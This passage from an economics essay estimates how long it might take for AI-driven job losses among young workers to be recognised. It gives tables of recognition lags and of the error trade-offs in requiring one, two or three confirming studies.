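3. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of occupations, the margin of error allowed for a fall of up to 0.39%.

So the comparison could not rule out that employers had converted every saved hour into job cuts. In an economy with about 160 million workers, that would mean roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs lost, which equals or exceeds most estimates of the losses from the China shock. There is no evidence that this happened. The calculation shows only that "no clear effect" is a much weaker finding than "no effect".

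It also rests on generous assumptions, such as people using AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing results. Another of their comparisons could exclude full conversion only if its margin of error shrank by 51% to 64%. That would take about four to eight times as much data, because margins of error usually shrink with the square root of the sample size.

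### How long recognition might take

The lag depends heavily on whether employers in many industries dismiss workers or mostly stop hiring, as they seem to have done so far. The table gives rough estimates for both cases.

| Step | If employers dismiss workers | If employers stop hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The loss grows large enough to stand out | 6–12 months | 2–3 years |
| Researchers publish a credible estimate | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
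| Others rule out rival explanations | 6–12 months | 1–3 years |
| A poll finds that most experts accept it | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
| **Total** | **1.5–3 years** | **4–8 years** |

These are judgements based on the earlier cases. Layoffs raise the unemployment rate, which the government publishes monthly, so the case in the first column resembles the inflation case. But even a sharp rise would not show that AI was the cause, and economists would have to separate AI's effect from that of an ordinary recession. The total is therefore longer than the eight months the Fed took to change its mind.

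The second column is closer to trade and the minimum wage. Arguments over method lasted six years after the New Jersey study and at least five after Rothwell's attack on the China study. One to three years is therefore optimistic, and it assumes that having many researchers with recent data speeds up revision. AI more likely than not began to reduce the hiring of young people in 2024. If it did, most surveyed economists would accept it between 2028 and 2032.

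Several things could push the date outside that range. If AI improves quickly and job losses become very large, economists will see them without subtle comparisons. A recession could delay agreement for years by giving everyone another explanation for the losses. Pollsters also have to ask about employment, not only unemployment, since displaced people may stop looking for work.

### Seeing losses that are not there

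A short lag is no achievement if economists would have reached the same conclusion had AI caused no job losses. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of finding that AI is causing job losses if it is, and a 30% chance of finding this if something else, such as high interest rates, is hurting the same occupations. Economists could accept the finding after one positive study, or wait until two or three independent studies all agree.

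| Positive studies required | Chance of accepting losses that AI did not cause | Chance of missing losses that it did |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two out of two | 9% | 36% |
| Three out of three | 3% | 49% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad and there is a 50% chance that AI is causing losses, requiring two studies gives the fewest mistakes on average. An economist who starts out putting that chance at only 20% should require three. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same two studies and disagree about whether to accept the result. Both should also check that the studies are independent, since many studies of AI use the same exposure scores.

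The 30% is plausible. Meng and Chen report that employment also fell similarly relative to other groups during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Some economists have also revised their views too quickly before, changing their minds about the minimum wage because of a job gain that later shrank to almost nothing.

A mistake in either direction would hurt graduates. If high interest rates are keeping them out of work and governments blame AI, governments may pay for retraining when cheaper borrowing would have brought the old jobs back. If AI is responsible and governments wait for interest rates to fall, graduates may spend years applying for jobs that no longer exist.

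Economists could reduce both risks by writing down forecasts about AI with numbers and dates, as the Fed does for inflation. For example, the gap among young workers was 19% in June 2026, according to the payroll records. Someone who thinks AI is the main cause might predict that the gap will exceed 25% by June 2028 even if interest rates fall and there is no recession, while someone who blames interest rates might predict that it will be below 10%.
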